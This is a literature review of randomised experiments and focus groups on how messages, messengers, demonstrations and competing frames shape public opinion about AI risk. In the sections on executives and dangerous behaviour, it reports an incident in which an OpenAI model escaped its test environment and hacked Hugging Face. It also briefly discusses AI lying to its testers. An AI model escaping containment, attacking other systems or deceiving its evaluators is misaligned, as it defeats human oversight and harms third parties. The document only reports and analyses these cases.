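The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues, has run randomised tests on about that scale. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on three online surveys of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Most participants read one of 32 short messages, and a control group in each survey read nothing. Each group had about 225 people. The messages offered definitions of AI, metaphors for how it reproduces society's biases, and appeals to values such as fairness and justice.

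The surveys measured what people believed after reading. The table shows the effects FrameWorks Institute published, as percentage changes relative to the control group.

| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3% in both |
| | Biased AI causes harm, including generative AI | +3% to +7% |
| People are involved at every stage of AI (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4% and −6% |
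| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +2%, not significant |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4% |
| | Biased AI causes harm | +4%, p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 |

The mention of power probably mattered more than the word "echo", because both messages used the echo metaphor but only the one about powerful people had a significant effect. Defining AI as a process that finds patterns in data was not enough by itself to make people see that AI can be biased. FrameWorks also recommends appeals to justice, which it says helped people see the harm that biased AI does to communities of colour and people on low incomes, but it gives no figure for this effect.

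These are measured effects on beliefs, so they are better evidence of persuasion than a ranking of favourite messages. But FrameWorks compared 32 messages with a control group on at least five sets of questions. That makes at least 160 comparisons, and about eight in 160 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. The published graphs cover only messages that FrameWorks recommends, so they probably make the messages look more effective than they are. All three surveys also asked about support for policies such as compulsory audits, but the graphs leave out those results.

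The surveys are also old. The first took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the last ended four months after it. FrameWorks Institute's toolkit *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026) nevertheless turns the findings into advice for current campaigns.

FrameWorks Institute also reports that people worry less about an AI takeover after reading that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". It welcomes this because it thinks existential fears come from a misconception and wants people to focus on bias. The evidence comes from interviews and from six focus groups with 36 people in August 2023. The large surveys included a question on whether AI could develop a consciousness but none on whether it could cause extinction. None of Grace and Young's ten arguments requires AI to be conscious, so telling people that it isn't may reassure them without answering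 any of those arguments.

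## Does it matter who gives the warning?

Company heads, scientists, politicians and former employees of AI companies have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and campaigners have to choose whom to quote. In the few relevant experiments, the speaker usually mattered much less than the message. But most of those experiments used vague sources, such as "a scientist", and none was about AI catastrophe.

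To test whether the source of a message matters, researchers show everyone the same words and randomly vary only the name or description of the speaker, so the wording can't explain any difference in response. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes four experiments of this kind. Participants read an argument against their own position on an issue such as vaccination. The researchers had prepared all the arguments, but told some participants that people had written them and others that AI had. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) reports that people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from AI, which they saw as more objective.

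Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed American voters quotations about AI from five public figures without naming the speakers. About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that developers must cultivate moral discernment, 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI is against the working man, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created. Because the speakers were unnamed, these figures measure only how appealing their words were. Measuring the effect of the Pope's name would have required a second, randomly chosen group who saw the same quotation with his name on it.

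A speaker's expertise could matter because most people can't check whether an AI system might escape human control. They can reasonably rely on someone who builds such systems, unless they suspect that person of misleading them. People may also be more likely to believe a claim that seems to go against the speaker's interests. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* notes that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all publicly said that AI could lead to human extinction. A company seems to gain nothing by saying this about its own product.

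Listeners may suspect that AI companies have commercial motives for warning about risk. Some critics think the largest AI companies support regulation because smaller rivals would struggle to comply with it, and many computer science professors at leading American universities shared that suspicion in Axios' *Expert survey* (2023).

There are also reasons to expect the speaker to matter little. If a text gives evidence, readers can judge it for themselves, and many will barely notice who is supposed to have supplied it.

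### Scientists and journalists

The best test of whether the source of a message about AI matters concerns the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) analysed answers from 2,142 Americans randomly assigned to a control group or one of four treatment groups, with about 430 people in each. Two treatment groups read a positive text saying that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. The other two read a negative text saying that if every Google search used AI, the searches would consume as much electricity as Ireland. For each text, one group read that the claims came from a scientist or a scientific study, and the other that they came from a news article.

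The table shows effects relative to the control group. Most questions used a scale from −100 to 100, and the standard errors are between 2 and 4 points.

| Outcome | Positive, scientist | Positive, news | Negative, scientist | Negative, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | −0.7 | +4.3 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
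| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| Intention to use chatbots more | −1.8 | +0.8 | −9.4 | −9.2 |

What people read made a large difference. Views of AI's effect on the environment were about 50 points apart between readers of the positive and negative texts. The negative text also lowered opinions of AI's effect on humanity, although it was only about energy. (The two texts differed in scope as well as tone, since the positive one was about buildings and the negative one about AI in general, so they can't show whether bad news is more powerful than good news.)

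The messenger changed beliefs about the environment by 2 points at most. Brodeur and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between messengers on only one outcome, the appeal of AI-enabled fridges, which the positive text increased more when it cited scientists. With 14 outcomes and two kinds of text, chance alone would produce one or two such results.

The evidence on policy is weaker. The negative text raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and by 3.3 points when it cited the news. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more on this question. With both messengers combined, the negative text raised support by only 5.4 points. A trial of this size would therefore probably miss the difference even if citing a scientist doubled the effect of a warning on support for regulation.

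The lack of a messenger effect on beliefs is surprising because people trusted scientists much more than the news media. Before the treatment, the control group's average trust was 74 out of 100 for scientists and 47 for the news media. But the cue was only a few words long and included no name, face or motive. Readers may also have assumed, correctly, that the news article was reporting scientists' work.

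PsyPost describes another experiment in which participants read the same policy text, credited to a human expert, an expert AI model or nobody. The label made little difference to how persuasive the text was.

Information about a speaker's motives may matter more. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. The chatbot was less persuasive when the researchers had described it as politically biased. If the same is true of people, a warning from an AI company could become less persuasive once a critic points out what the company stands to gain.

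### Messages about scientific consensus

A campaigner can report that nearly all scientists agree, instead of quoting one scientist. This approach draws on the gateway belief model, which psychologists developed for climate change. In this model, people who learn of a scientific consensus first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. They then bring their own beliefs and worries closer to the scientists' view, which makes them more supportive of action. The estimate of agreement is called the "gateway" because all the later changes depend on it. Experimenters call this kind of belief, through which a message changes another attitude, a mediator.

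van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans, most of whom read that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. Compared with a control group, the message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points. The researchers then estimated how much each change in belief went with a change in the next one, with everything measured from 0 to 100. Multiplying their estimates along the chain gives the effect of the message at each step:

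- belief that climate change is happening: 12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5 points
- belief that humans cause it: 12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.9 points
- worry: (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.5 × 0.07) + (1.9 × 0.13) ≈ 1.2 points
- support for action: (1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.2 × 0.19) ≈ 0.5 points

So a large change in what people think scientists believe leads to a half-point change in support for action, and even that figure assumes that each step causes the next. Random assignment shows that the message changed people's estimates of agreement, but the later steps are correlations between changes in their answers, and something else could have caused both changes.

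*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found a similar pattern among 10,527 people. The message corrected people's estimates of agreement among scientists by 0.47 standard deviations, but changed their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10. The effect on worry was 0.05 and could have been zero, and the message did not directly raise support for public action.

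*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied the gateway model to AI in two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific agreement led people to perceive more consensus, which went with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. The messages worked through those beliefs and feelings to increase support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. Hope played a larger part among people who thought scientists could work together effectively, and beliefs among those who did not.

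These were indirect effects, which researchers estimate by multiplying the effects at each step, as in the climate calculation. An indirect effect can be statistically significant even when people who did and did not see the message end up with nearly the same level of support. The messages also encouraged support for AI, so the results show at most that the model can work for good news about the technology.

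A more basic problem for warnings about existential risk is that AI experts disagree about it. Climate campaigners can cite a 97% consensus among climate scientists, but AI researchers' median risk estimate of 5% may reassure some readers. The argument from expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts survey. An accurate message would also have to mention the disagreement, and van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which even a little scientific dissent reduced public support for environmental policy. If the gateway model applies to AI risk, telling people that experts are divided could make them less worried.

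This model may not apply to AI risk at all. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, a study of consensus messages about medicinal cannabis, notes that researchers have tested the model mainly on climate change, usually with the 97% figure and a pie chart, and that some doubt whether the results carry over to other subjects. Landrum and Slater describe the influence of consensus messages on public opinion as "hotly debated" even for climate change.

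Campaigners can avoid the disagreement over probabilities by asking experts to endorse a broader claim, as in the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues call the statement the most successful effort of its kind at winning public and media attention, but see little strong evidence that such warnings from authority figures have increased public interest in regulating AI. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much interest there would have been without the statement. Unlike a consensus message, a list of signatories also doesn't show what share of the field agrees.

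### How Americans see AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' views of AI scientists with their views of scientists in general and climate scientists. A national survey of 1,716 adults in February 2025 covered AI scientists and scientists in general, and one of 1,538 adults in November 2023 covered climate scientists. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 5, and higher is more favourable. The last row gives the gap between liberals' and conservatives' overall ratings.

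| | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Americans saw AI scientists as fairly competent, but trusted them less than other scientists and thought their work was causing unintended consequences. Ratings had barely changed since a similar survey in February 2024, although more people were using AI.

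Low trust in AI scientists may weaken their warnings less than their reassurances. Someone who thinks these scientists are careless has little reason to believe them when they say a system is safe, but may well believe them when they say it is dangerous. Walter and colleagues' surveys can't test this because they measured opinions of scientists, not responses to anything scientists said.

The small political gap suggests that warnings from AI scientists might divide Americans less than warnings from climate scientists do. In 2025, Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". The gap may have grown since then.

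### Warnings from AI executives

In the summer of 2026, the firm Engagious ran separate focus groups on AI risk for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants took part in dial tests, turning a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened to it. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, they heard an argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned of it. Engagious reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

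For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them, and Engagious says the incident had "a sizable persuasive effect".

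An account of something that has happened may well persuade people better than a prediction by a company head, but comparing the rounds can't establish this because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also began to acknowledge that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. Nobody was randomly assigned to a round, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade to begin with.

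The focus groups also did not isolate the effect of the speaker, because the July script used the executives' warnings as the reason to worry and the August script gave a different reason. To test the speaker's effect, Engagious would have needed to keep the story of the incident the same and randomly vary who told it, for example Altman or an independent security researcher.

Distrust of executives could plausibly explain the weak response in July, though this distrust is not limited to conservatives. TechSpot reports an August 2026 poll in which CNBC and Generational Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. At least 65% distrusted each leader. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%, followed by Altman at 31% and Musk at 30%. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei attributes the public's negative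 view of AI mainly to a long-standing distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, rather than to warnings from AI leaders like himself.

### Party leaders and former employees

Cues from political parties can change opinions on other subjects. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which parties supported a hypothetical American trade agreement. Support fell among people who read that their own party opposed it or that the other party backed it.

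*Ad Machina*, a survey experiment with about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024, asked whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Donald Trump had first appointed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party. People were more willing to let AI set the rate when they read that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. This party cue was about the official whom AI would replace, though, and the experiment included no warning about AI.

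Party leaders might sway opinion on AI more than on older issues because voters have not yet divided along party lines. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That agreement might not last if one party's leaders took up warnings of catastrophe and the other party's leaders mocked them.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed a more direct test. In a representative American survey, they randomly varied both the content and the source of media messages about AI, then measured support for regulation. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, but not extinction.

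No randomised trial appears to have attributed the same warning of catastrophe to both a named AI executive and a former employee. The comparison would be useful because a former employee has inside knowledge but may no longer profit from the company's success. If the former employee were more persuasive, the executive's financial interest would be a likely reason. A trial with four speakers would need about 6,300 people to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two of them, or about 2,300 if participants also answered the questions beforehand and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.8.

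## Do demonstrations and first-hand use change minds?

People have to trust a warning about what AI can do, but they can judge for themselves when they watch a demonstration or use a chatbot. In the few experiments on this, people who used a chatbot came to think better of AI, while people who read that AI would soon take jobs changed their views very little. Watching AI do the main task of their own job seems to affect people's views on restricting the technology.

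Hearing about AI, watching it work and using it could each raise or lower alarm. A translator who hears that AI can translate contracts may be alarmed, or she may dismiss the claim as hype. If she watches AI translate a contract in seconds, the claim is harder to dismiss, and the AI may look like her replacement because she has no part in the work. A clumsy translation would reassure her. If she uses AI on a contract she is translating, she chooses what to keep and catches its mistakes, so it may look more like a tool, but she may also find that she has little to add.

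### Three tasks with ChatGPT

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested first-hand use on 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom from July 19 to 28, 2023. They encouraged 504 randomly chosen people to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. Participants improved a rude, badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult text adapted from a law school admission test. They then gave their views on AI and social policy.

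| View | Share of control group | Effect of using ChatGPT (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am likely to lose my job to AI, software or a robot within five years | 19% | −2.7 | 2.4 |
| I am likely to lose my job to someone better with technology within five years | 9% | +0.2 | 1.8 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 | 2.9 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +7.5 | 3.1 |
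| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 | 3.0 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 | 3.1 |

Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs. A rise of more than about two points on the question about losing a job to technology is unlikely, given the small standard error. The other four effects are all favourable to AI and statistically significant.

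Yet people who had used ChatGPT also wanted more help from the government. On a five-point scale, support for government-provided training rose by 0.21 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Support for guaranteeing everyone a job rose by 0.14 points and support for a decent standard of living for the unemployed by 0.13, but neither increase is significant at the 5% level. The abstract of the published version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), reports an effect only on "activating" policies, which help people into work.

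ChatGPT users also placed themselves 0.33 points further left on a 0-to-10 left-right scale. Haslberger and colleagues doubt that half an hour with a chatbot changed anyone's ideology. The left-right question came after the ones on social policy, so people who had just supported more government help may have wanted to sound consistent.

### Why support for government help rose

The researchers expected ChatGPT to make people fear for their own jobs and therefore want protection, much as people buy insurance when they feel at risk. Support rose but fear did not, so they propose a "sociotropic" explanation, in which people were thinking of society and not only of themselves. On this account, participants found ChatGPT useful and expected to benefit from it, but realised that less skilled users might lose their jobs through no fault of their own.

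The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not register it in advance or ask participants whether they expected *other* people to lose their jobs. Participants' open-ended answers also fit it poorly. When asked what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market, ChatGPT users wrote slightly less than the control group about job losses, retraining and income support, and slightly more about AI's limitations. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users may have thought large-scale help less necessary, which is hard to reconcile with greater concern for workers who lose out.

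The results for separate groups of participants also leave room for self-interest:

| Group | Expect to lose job to someone better with technology (control group) | Same, ChatGPT users | Change in support for helping the unemployed (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8% | 10% | +0.28 |
| Women | 13% | 7% | −0.29 |
| No degree | 6% | 14% | +0.30 |
| Degree | 11% | 8% | +0.06 |

Women became less worried about being replaced by a more skilled person, and their support for helping the unemployed fell. People without degrees became more worried, and their support rose. The insurance theory predicts this pattern, which does not show up in the average across all participants. However, the sample included only 335 women and 213 people without degrees, and the rise in men's worry could easily be due to chance. A larger trial is needed to confirm the pattern.

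The task on universal basic income offers another possible explanation. Everyone read the two texts, but only the treated group could ask ChatGPT about them, and its answers may have made government support more appealing. Using texts on an unrelated subject would rule this out.

### A chatbot and the threat to humanity

The largest effect in the experiment was a 10-point fall in the share of people who saw AI as a serious threat to humanity. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk had moved opinion the other way, though on different scales. Editing an email with a chatbot provides almost no evidence about whether future AI could escape human control. People may have judged all AI by the chatbot they used, or a pleasant experience may have improved their opinion of AI in general.

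Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. Haslberger and colleagues encouraged them to use ChatGPT on tasks chosen to show what it could do, then asked them whether AI was beneficial. Such a demand effect could explain part of the improvement in attitudes to AI, but it would not explain why support for retraining rose.

Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, because the researchers could not build the chatbot into the survey. Only 30% used it at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it. The researchers think complete beginners would have reacted more strongly. But few people had an account by the spring of 2023. The polling company YouGov had to ask 34,211 people to find 5,350 who did, and those without one may have had less favourable views to begin with.

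Two studies of students also link use with less fear, but neither had a randomly assigned control group. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey on computing education, found that college and university students who used generative AI more had more positive attitudes to it. Using it for programming was only weakly linked to being less worried. Liking AI may lead students to use it, rather than the other way round.

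*SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025) followed students through a course in which they used AI. Beforehand, they tended to assume the worst about jobs. Afterwards, their confidence that they could use AI to achieve their goals had risen by 0.63 standard deviations, and some had become less afraid. One student said that "understanding it has made me fear it less". Two felt surer of finding a niche that AI would affect less. These changes may not be due to using AI, because the students were also taught for a semester, and people who hope to work in a field have reason to convince themselves that the field has a future.

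### Watching AI do your job

Although many jobs involve editing emails, it is a core task in few of them. In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished manuscript, Anelli, Colantone and colleagues (2025) tested a more direct threat to workers' jobs. They showed workers videos of large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) performing the most frequent core task of the viewer's own occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, presumably by raising it, but had no such effect on support for classic redistribution. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

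If the videos did raise support for restricting AI, their effect was nearly the opposite of using ChatGPT, which made people less keen on limiting AI and more supportive of retraining. This might be because the viewers saw AI do their work without them, whereas the ChatGPT users stayed in charge. But the tasks and participants also differed, so the contrast is not enough to establish that watching AI is more alarming than using it.

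People may show this pattern without seeing AI at work. Haslberger and colleagues cite a 2022 study in Spain by Gallego and colleagues, in which people who only received information about technological risks became more supportive of slowing technological change but not of compensating those who lose from it. A trial could isolate the effect of watching by showing some workers a video of AI doing their core task and giving others a written description of the same performance.

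Haslberger's *How do people reason about social protection in the age of AI?* describes a planned trial that would compare the effects of demonstrations and forecasts on 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Participants will perform a task themselves, then watch a video of about 90 seconds that presents AI as either a co-worker or a competitor. They will also see an expert's optimistic or pessimistic predictions about the economy. Some will get a reassuring demonstration with a gloomy forecast and others the reverse, which should show which has more influence. Haslberger calls the demonstration an "experience treatment", but the AI part is closer to watching AI than to using it.

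### Forecasts

People may worry more about losing their jobs to AI if they think it will happen soon. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 on 2,440 American adults, in a study summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). A control group received no forecast. Three other groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third.

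Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job losses than the one with the later date, and they did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that reading a forecast increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not affect policy views. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts also did little to change when people expected job losses to happen.

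Oddly, 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim that AI would take their jobs within two years. This is possible, but one significant result among three does not show that 2060 worked better than the other dates. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. The trial could then reliably detect a difference between two dates only if it was at least 0.16 standard deviations, so it can rule out a large effect of urgency but not a small one.

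These results agree with earlier studies by Zhang, which Haslberger and colleagues also cite. In those studies, information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not the policies they wanted. One difficulty is that sceptical readers can't check a forecast. Someone who doubts that AI can do a nurse's work will probably still doubt it after reading a prediction of when it will.

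### Progress charts and dangerous behaviour

A chart of past progress offers readers more evidence than a date alone. The best-known chart for AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a professional software engineer would need for each of 228 tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, which it calls the system's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the chart, cites Steinhardt's comparison of it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Steinhardt thinks METR's chart could alert people to AI risk as the Keeling Curve alerted them to climate change.

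No randomised trial appears to have tested whether seeing the chart of AI time horizons changes people's minds. The chart could help people who underestimate exponential growth, a tendency that Trippenbach and colleagues see as an obstacle to warnings about AI. But it is easy to misread. A one-hour time horizon means that the AI succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a human an hour, not that the AI works for an hour. Readers may also see rapid progress at programming as good news, so a trial would need to ask participants separately when they expect AI to reach particular abilities and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

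The same distinction applies to demonstrations. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Some have delusional optimism about [...]* separates demonstrations of capability from demonstrations of misalignment, the pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. A video of AI breaking into a computer network would show capability, while one of AI lying to its testers would be evidence of misalignment. Someone who already expects AI to become powerful but assumes it will be benevolent might learn little from the break-in and more from the lie.

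Even the lie might not persuade everyone. The commenter notes that some sceptics expect a truly superintelligent system to reflect on humanity and life. If they think this reflection would make it kind, they can dismiss bad behaviour by a less intelligent system as a passing flaw. Viewers may also think researchers staged the test, or feel reassured that the researchers caught the problem. Another commenter doubts that any demonstration could persuade the most stubborn people, and argues that the useful question is what proportion of government decision-makers it would influence.

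No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to watch AI behave dangerously in a safety test and then measured their risk estimates. The nearest evidence comes from focus groups that heard about the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. Engagious had not expected to need a real example of harm to make catastrophe seem plausible. Participants were horrified, but they only heard about the incident, so their reaction shows how people respond to a vivid account. Many compared it to films such as *The Terminator*, perhaps because the script mentioned Hollywood.

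### Experiments with older AI

In July 2023, the strongest model available to ChatGPT users was GPT-4, which could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person about 4 minutes. Free accounts used the weaker GPT-3.5. As of late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, over a hundred times as long. Haslberger and colleagues therefore measured reactions to a writing assistant that needed constant direction. An AI agent that completes a day's work while its user does something else might impress people more, frighten them more, or both.

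In *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), University of St.Gallen researchers expect that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and companies adopt it more widely. Self-interest may also influence policy views more than it did in 2023, once it becomes clearer who gains and who loses.

The public has changed as well. In YouGov's 2023 screening survey, 82% of people had never used ChatGPT. Many have used a chatbot since, so they would now learn less from half an hour with one. Menon and Zhang's participants read forecasts before AI agents could do a day's work, when it was easier to dismiss a claim that AI would replace software engineers by 2026. Participants in a new trial might respond differently to a forecast set two years ahead.

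## What happens when people hear both sides?

In most of the experiments described so far, people received one message and no reply to it. In public debate, critics soon answer warnings that AI could end humanity by saying that the danger is hype or that rules would kill innovation. The few experiments that gave people both sides suggest that opposing messages about AI partly or wholly offset each other. In the largest one, the gloomier side had more influence.

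### Competing frames

Political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman set out the standard theory of such contests in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) and related articles. They treat an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations:

opinion = (weight of benefits × value of benefits) + (weight of dangers × value of dangers)

Suppose a voter rates the benefits of AI at +60 and its dangers at −60, and gives each a weight of 0.5. Her opinion of AI is the weighted sum, which is 0. An article on medical breakthroughs might raise the weight of the benefits to 0.7 and lower the weight of the dangers to 0.3, raising her opinion to +24. An article on loss of control might reverse those weights and lower her opinion to −24. If she reads both and they are equally strong, the weights return to 0.5 and her opinion to 0. If the warning is stronger, the benefits might end up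 with a weight of 0.4 and the dangers 0.6, making her opinion −12.

In this theory, a strong argument is one that people find relevant and compelling, whether or not it is true. Chong and Druckman tested the theory on limits to urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it, and hearing competing arguments changed the effects of framing but did not eliminate them. They also argue that a weak argument can backfire when people hear it next to a strong one.

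A full test needs four groups, which hear neither message, each message alone, or both. Here are two imaginary results for support for safety testing of AI:

| Group | If the messages cancel | If the warning wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 60% | 60% |
| Warning only | 70% | 70% |
| Counterargument only | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 60% | 68% |

Only the last row differs, but readers need the other rows to interpret it, because support among people who hear both messages would also stay at 60% if neither message had any effect.

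### One sentence for AI and one against

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read a "social progress" sentence, which said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that AI would disrupt lives and could end humanity. A third group read both sentences in random order, and a control group read neither. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three answers into a support score from 0 to 4.

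| Sentence | People | Mean support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 469 | 2.50 |
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

The only significant difference, a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, was between the two groups that read a single sentence. Neither sentence had a significant effect compared with the control group.

If the effects of the two sentences simply added up, they would cancel out, and people who read both would average 2.50 + 0.09 − 0.09 = 2.50. Their actual average was 2.55, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The result fits equally well with the positive sentence outweighing the warning, because 2.55 is also close to 2.59, the average for people who read only the positive sentence. It seems less likely that the warning outweighed the positive sentence, since people who read only the warning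 averaged 2.41. However, the gap between 2.55 and 2.41 was not significant once Bingaman and colleagues had corrected for the number of comparisons. They would have needed about 1,600 people per group, more than three times as many as they had, to reliably detect effects as small as 0.09 points.

The order of the two sentences made no significant difference. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, the counterarguments that seemed to lower risk estimates always came last.

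Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures beside the text. Participants saw no picture, virtual assistants (an Amazon Echo Dot and the Siri logo), friendly-looking robots, or menacing film characters from *The Terminator* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the positive sentence appeared with the virtual assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when the warning appeared with the film villains. If all 16 combinations of text and picture were equally effective, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance, so the gap of 0.48 is probably not all chance. A warning may therefore counter a positive message better if the picture beside it is also negative.

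A single sentence is a weak treatment, and many participants will have encountered both ideas before. In a 2022 analysis of a national panel survey, Brewer and others found that people brought up both social progress and Pandora's box themselves. Longer texts don't necessarily have more effect. In an experiment on students for the master's thesis *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), Obozintsev found that an article combining the two frames produced stronger positive emotions about AI but did not change opinions of it.

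### A politician who gives both sides

The trial by Battiston and colleagues tested longer texts on far more people. 2,691 people read the balanced statement, in which the fictitious politician called the impact of automation and AI uncertain. The politician weighed higher productivity and new jobs against job losses and gains that go mostly to "tech tycoons", then promised to promote AI and protect workers from it.

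The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of each statement on the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene. The standard errors are about 2 points for each country and 1.2 for all three together.

| Country | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Sum of the two | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −5.7 | +6.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Germany | −2.4 | +2.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Italy | +0.4 | +10.8 | +11.2 | +8.5 |
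| All three | −2.6 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +4.0 |

The balanced statement's effect was close to the sum of the two one-sided statements' effects. The two sides cancelled out in Germany and may have done so in the United States. In Italy the pessimistic argument outweighed the optimistic one, as the theory predicts when only one argument has force. However, the balanced statement gave each side less space than the one-sided statements did, so its true effect might be nearer to the average of theirs, about 2 points. The trial is not precise enough to rule that out.

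Even when opposing messages cancel out on average, they can influence the arguments people give. Battiston and colleagues asked participants to type two arguments for or against intervention. The pessimistic statement raised the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points, and the optimistic one raised the share who used market-friendly arguments by 8.3 points. The balanced statement raised both, by 5.5 and 2.9 points, so its readers had apparently taken in something from each side.

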